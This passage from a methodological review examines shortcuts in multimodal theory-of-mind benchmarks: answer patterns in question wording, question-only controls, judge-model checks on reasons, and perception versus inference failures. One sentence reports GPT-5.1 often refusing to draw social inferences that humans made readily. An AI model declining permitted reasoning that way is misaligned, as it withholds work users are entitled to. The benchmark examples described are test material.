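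For types 1.1 and 1.2, the rule is close to the inference the questions are meant to test. For type 1.3, the rule depends on which questions the generator leaves out. Suppose the question about Charles and the salmon named a cabinet he hasn't reached yet, instead of the fridge he passed. He might well think the salmon is there, but the rule would still give "thinks there isn't". MMToM-QA's definition of type 1.3 excludes such questions, and the rule would no longer work reliably if they were added.

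The rule should also work on the smaller test with human-controlled characters, because the same generator wrote its questions.

LLaVA's results show how a fixed answer can look like skill. With video alone and two worked examples in its prompt, LLaVA scored 0% on types 1.1 and 1.2 and 100% on type 1.3. A model that always chose "thinks there isn't" would get the same scores. The 100% alone would suggest that LLaVA had followed a long search perfectly, although it received only six frames of each video.

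### Adding the goal questions

Type 2.2 questions contain a shortcut in their wording. The premise names an object that the person doesn't think is in the container. That object is one of the two options, and the correct answer is always the other one. In Mark's case, a reader can choose the cupcake without knowing where he is or what he has done.

The other three types of goal question have no such premise. The next table shows what a program would score, in percent, if it guessed on those types and followed the rules on everything else. In the "Wording only" column, the program uses "thinks there is" for every belief question and the unnamed object for type 2.2. In the next column, it also uses the person's latest action. The last two columns give GPT-4's scores from the description, also in percent.

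| Question type | Wording only | Wording and latest action | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 True belief | 100 | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| 1.2 False belief | 100 | 100 | 12 | 39 |
| 1.3 Longer search | 0 | 100 | 77 | 96 |
| 2.1 Goal, true belief | 50 | 50 | 48 | 72 |
| 2.2 Goal, false belief | 100 | 100 | 43 | 100 |
| 2.3 Goal, after looking | 50 | 50 | 3 | 0 |
| 2.4 Goal, far away | 50 | 50 | 43 | 45 |
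| **Overall** | 64.6 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |

A program that knew these patterns and read only the question would score about 65% overall, as high as the reasoning model o3-mini-high scored in 2025 from the combined text. If it also read the latest action, it would score about 81%, which is higher than BIP-ALM's 76.7% and about equal to the 81.3% of the later method in which a small model steers a large one.

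This doesn't mean that any of those systems used the rules. A person can write such a rule because they know the correct answers, but a model that has seen no example questions has no way to learn it. GPT-4 scored 12% on false-belief questions, so it wasn't following the belief rule. A method is more likely to use the rules if it learns from MMToM-QA's own questions and answers, or if its designers try several versions and keep the one that scores highest. Jin and colleagues guarded against the first risk by leaving example questions out of the training set.

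The shortcut in type 2.2 would be removed if some questions used the opposite premise, such as that Mark thinks there is a water glass in the cabinet. The better answer would then be the water glass, not the unnamed object.

### What GPT-4 may have learned from two examples

Two worked examples raised GPT-4's score to 100% on type 2.2 but left it at zero on type 2.3. Both types ask what someone wants when the container in front of them doesn't have it, so a model that had learned from the examples how beliefs and goals lead to actions should have improved on both.

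A model that had learned to choose the object not named in the premise would improve only on type 2.2, because type 2.3 has no premise. This matches the scores. Two examples also raised GPT-4's type 2.2 score from 38% to 75% when it had captions of the video but no written description, so much of what it learned didn't depend on knowing what was in the home.

GPT-4's score also depended heavily on the prompt. Given the same description, it got every type 2.2 question right with one prompt, but only 5% right when the researchers asked it to reason step by step without examples. People who read the description got 77% right.

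None of this proves that GPT-4 copied a pattern. The premise states Mark's belief without explaining why it matters, so GPT-4 may have reasoned correctly once an example showed how to use it. Its score on type 2.3 was already so low that it fell to zero by missing only two more questions. It also improved on types 1.3 and 2.1, where the unnamed-object rule doesn't apply. Reversing the premise would distinguish the two explanations. If GPT-4 had only learned to choose the unnamed object, it would choose the cupcake even when Mark thinks the water glass is there.

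### PsycheMME without the video

*PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes the question-only control that MMToM-QA lacks. The benchmark has 1,000 questions on 630 recordings of social situations. The questions cover what people feel and need, when someone should respond, what they should say and do, and whether an offer of help would overstep a boundary. The table shows how two small models scored when given different parts of the input.

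| Input | Qwen3.5-9B | MiniCPM-V 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 64.0 | 57.2 |
| Transcript, no video | 67.0 | 60.1 |
| Video, no transcript | 73.4 | 65.7 |
| Transcript and one image | 72.3 | 66.2 |
| Video and transcript | 76.5 | 69.7 |

Qwen earned more than four-fifths of its full score without seeing or hearing anything. Each score is an equally weighted average over eight abilities and combines 890 multiple-choice questions with 110 that require a written answer. The paper doesn't give a chance level or the number of options per question. But multiple-choice questions have at least two options, so random guessing would average at most 50% on them, and it would earn almost nothing on the written answers. Both models therefore scored well above chance from the question alone.

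Social norms probably explain part of this. If a question asks how to respond to someone who has refused help, a considerate option will look better than a pushy one whatever the video shows. Knowing these norms is a real part of social understanding, and a person could use them too, but choosing an answer this way isn't evidence that the model has understood the people in the recording.

The video mattered most for questions about who was speaking or acting. Without it, Qwen's score on these fell by 31 points and MiniCPM's by 45. On the other seven abilities, adding the video to the transcript raised scores by an average of only about 6 points for Qwen and 5 for MiniCPM, as calculated from the overall scores, which weight all eight abilities equally. The transcript and a single image from the middle of the clip were enough for most of the full score, so many questions don't require a model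 to follow how the scene develops.

### A check on the model's reasons

PsycheMME also tries to catch correct answers that have no basis in the scene. Each model must give short reasons, and another model, Qwen3.8-27B, compares them with the annotators' written list of relevant cues. The adjusted score for a question is

v = a × c × e × ℓ / 1.44

Here a is the credit for the answer, from 0 to 1, and c is 1 if the model gave an informative reason and 0 if it didn't. The judge rates how well the cues support the reasons (e) and how logical the reasons are (ℓ), each up to 1.2. Dividing by 1.44 (1.2 × 1.2) keeps the maximum score at 1.

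This adjustment reveals that some correct answers were lucky or poorly grounded. Across 17 models, the judge rated the reasons given for 50% of correct answers about when to respond as weakly supported or contradicted, compared with 8% of correct answers to other single-choice questions. In one case, Gemini chose the right response but justified it with something from the wrong part of the video.

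However, the adjustment doesn't reveal when a model has seen no video. With the question alone, Qwen's score fell from 64.0 to 57.1 after the adjustment, so it kept 89% of its credit, compared with 87% when it had the video and transcript. MiniCPM kept 87% without the scene and 83% with it. If the check reliably detected reasons that didn't come from the scene, the question-only scores should have fallen much further.

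One likely cause is that the judge compares one text with another. If the question mentions that a woman is hesitating, a model can cite her hesitation without seeing it. The questions a model answers correctly without the video may also be the ones whose wording describes the important cues. Either way, when a model gives a plausible reason for its answer, that is weak evidence that it used the video.

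### Filtering out easy questions in SIV-Bench

Kong, Zu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove shortcuts while building *SIV-Bench*. The test uses 2,792 clips from TikTok and YouTube and has 5,455 questions about what is visible, what people intend or feel, how they are related, and what will happen next. Each question has one correct option and four wrong ones, so guessing would score 20%.

Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote candidate questions from the videos, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the wrong options. Three models then answered every candidate, and the researchers discarded the questions that all three got right. At least two people checked each remaining question, which left 3,096. Annotators wrote another 2,359 questions themselves. A final step made the options more similar in style and length, since a correct answer that is longer than the others can stand out.

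The filter removes a question if all three models get it right, but this doesn't show whether the wording gave the answer away or the video made it obvious. A question stays in if only two of the three models use its shortcut. The 2,359 questions that people wrote came after this filter, and they pair a person's correct answer with a language model's wrong ones. The correct and wrong answers could therefore still differ in content even when their length and style match.

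Kong and colleagues also tested whether models rely on speech and on-screen text in the videos. Removing the text lowered scores by 0.9% on average, and removing the sound lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 1.4%. The losses were larger on questions about feelings, intentions and relationships than on questions about visible things. These tests can't detect shortcuts in the questions or answer options, which stayed the same in every version.

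Models were usually better at hypothetical questions (what would happen if something in the scene were different) than at predicting what would happen next. The researchers suggest that models may draw on social common sense learned from text. That would be reasonable, but it could make the video less necessary.

### Shortcuts in the picture

Perception can introduce its own shortcuts. Kong and colleagues found that models often judged how people were related from the setting. For example, models took people in a classroom to be a teacher and a student, even when the people's behaviour didn't support this. Models also classified some friends as teammates because both wore sports uniforms, although the uniforms belonged to different teams.

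A question-only control would miss these errors because the shortcut is in the image. A better control would keep the setting and change the behaviour, for example by showing two teachers talking in a classroom. Researchers can do this in a simulator by moving one object or closing one door, but with TikTok clips they have to find another video with the same setting and different behaviour.

### Removing the video or damaging it

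Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modality Fault Lines* that removing a channel changes the task. A model that normally receives a video may behave strangely without one, so a fall in its score could reflect the unfamiliar input as well as the missing evidence. Instead of removing channels, they damage the text, images and sound, for example by deleting words, adding visual noise or muting part of the sound.

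The SCEval test has 273 examples from three existing benchmarks, including one on social reasoning. People checked that the damaged images and sounds were still interpretable. At the heaviest setting, visual noise lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 84.2% to 73.6%, and deleting words lowered it to 72.6%. Gemini therefore depended to some extent on both the visual input and the words. Low resolution and changes in brightness had almost no effect on its accuracy.

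Damaging the inputs is also an imperfect control, because noise may distract a model as well as hide evidence from it. When the images were very noisy, all 14 models did worse with slightly damaged text than with badly damaged text, and Kang and colleagues say this comparison doesn't reveal the cause.

Another option is to replace the evidence with something normal but irrelevant. PsycheMME does this with the written history that accompanies some questions, such as a person's earlier requests and preferences. On 40 of these questions, Qwen scored 82.5% with the right history, 42.5% with none and 45.0% with someone else's. The gain therefore came from the content of the history, not from having more text. A video version could pair Emily's question with a clip of a different search. If a model's score hardly changed, the model wasn't relying on what Emily did.

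### Stories that don't need their pictures

Even a test with pictures can include questions that are answerable from the text alone. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 591 illustrated stories based on a set of tasks for children. In 399 of them, the text contains everything needed to answer, while the other 192 require information from the pictures. The next table gives scores on the 399 stories, where a story counts as correct only if the model answers all of its questions correctly.

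| | Text only | Text and pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.1 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 78.7 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 93.2 | 92.5 |

This subset tests whether unnecessary pictures help or distract. The pictures helped people and GPT-4o a little and made almost no difference to GPT-5.4 or Claude. But in one small category, which combines beliefs about beliefs with desires, Claude's score fell from 57% to 29% with the pictures.

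The subset can't show whether models can infer beliefs from what they see, because the models don't have to see anything. Its stories also still have a narrator. In one, Leo tells his mother that he wants a robot instead of a race car, and the text adds that "Mom did not hear Leo ask for the robot." This is the same kind of clue as in Kosinski's story about the cat, and adding a picture of a noisy toy shop doesn't remove it. Chen and colleagues report that Gemini, which wrote the first drafts, sometimes made the answer too explicit. They corrected such problems by hand.

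The 192 stories that depend on pictures are the better test of perception. In a pilot with the original children's tasks, Gemini 3.0 Pro solved 29 of 31 text stories but 5 of 8 that relied on images. Eight stories are too few to measure the difference, and the scores don't show whether Gemini misread the pictures or misunderstood the people in them.

### When a model misses the wine glass

Shortcuts make a model look better at theory of mind than it is, while poor perception can make it look worse. If a model misses the wine glass that Emily walks past, perhaps because that moment fell between two frames, it may reasonably conclude that she wants one.

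Factual questions about the same clip can help to separate poor perception from poor reasoning about goals. Researchers could ask whether there was a glass on the table, whether Emily walked past it, and which cabinet she opened. If a model gets these wrong, its mistake about Emily's goal doesn't show that it reasons badly about goals. If it gets them right and still answers that Emily wants a wine glass, poor perception is a less likely explanation. The factual questions should come in a separate conversation, because asking about the glass draws attention to it. They also need their own question-only control, since a model might guess without the clip that a wine glass would be on a table.

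On SIV-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.1% on questions about visible things and 54.3% on questions about feelings, intentions and relationships. The gap suggests that perception isn't its only problem. But the two sets of questions ask about different details, so a model could recognise someone's clothes and still miss the glance that reveals what that person intends.

A perfect-perception condition offers a more direct comparison. The model receives the simulator's true record of the objects and actions, so it doesn't have to extract them from the video. If its score rises sharply, it had trouble seeing or remembering the scene, but if the score stays low, it has trouble reasoning from the facts. GPT-4o scored low on MuMA-ToM even with the true list of actions, which suggests that it had trouble with inference.

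This condition can bring verbal shortcuts back. A sentence such as "Emily walked past the wine glass without taking it" shows the model which fact matters. Listing every object and movement avoids this, but the model then has to search a long text, and it may answer wrongly because it missed the right line. Researchers can reduce both problems by describing every scene in the same format, whatever the question, and running the question-only control on the same questions.

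A model can sometimes fail because its input lacks necessary information, even when its perception and inference are sound. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the video shows a person close to a microwave, but only the text includes the fact that a cupcake is inside. From the video alone, BIP-ALM predicts that someone who wants a cupcake will try another place, such as a cabinet. The text alone gives it the cupcake's location but not the person's position beside the microwave. It needs both inputs to predict that the person will open the microwave. A low video-only score on such a question would not mean that a model had poor perception.

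An improvement after adding visual information can be misleading too. GPT-4's score on MMToM-QA's false-belief questions rose from 12% to 37% when it received captions of the video along with the description. But the description already contained what those questions require, and people did equally well on them without the video. The captions may have helped by repeating the relevant action or directing attention to it.

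Models can also withhold inferences they could make. Kong and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 often refused to draw social conclusions from people's appearance, even where human participants did so readily. This looks more like caution learned in training than a failure to see or reason. The study used 200 of SIV-Bench's hardest questions, on which people scored 74.4%, Gemini 3 Pro 45.5% and GPT-5.1 39.0%. The researchers chose the questions that models most often got wrong, so the gap between people and models is larger than it would be on ordinary questions.

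### Are question-and-answer tests broken?

The position paper *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (Riemer and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader objection that better controls wouldn't fully answer. Psychologists can usually assume that a person who correctly predicts what someone will do can also use that prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue that this assumption is unsafe for language models, which may reason differently when they answer a question than when they act. For example, a model could predict that its opponent in rock-paper-scissors will play rock again and still fail to play paper.

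They therefore want tests of functional as well as literal theory of mind. In their experiments, many open models predicted a partner's behaviour well but adapted to it poorly, even when the partner followed a very simple strategy. Video doesn't remove this problem, because a model that watches Emily and chooses "cupcake" is still only answering a question about her.

The best argument for testing models with questions is that acting adds other ways to fail. In MOSAIC, some models chose the right box but then turned the wrong way. In EnactToM, an agent may have known what its partner needed to hear but sent the message too late. A question removes the navigation and most of the planning, so it can isolate an inference from other skills.

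Questions can also test for some of the inconsistency that worries Riemer and colleagues. Chen and colleagues cite the position paper when they criticise tests that ask a single question. CoMMET gives credit only when a model answers every question in a developing story correctly, and GridToM's joint score requires the right answer to both versions of a scene. These methods make it harder to succeed with isolated guesses, but they don't test whether a model would use the belief it has just described.
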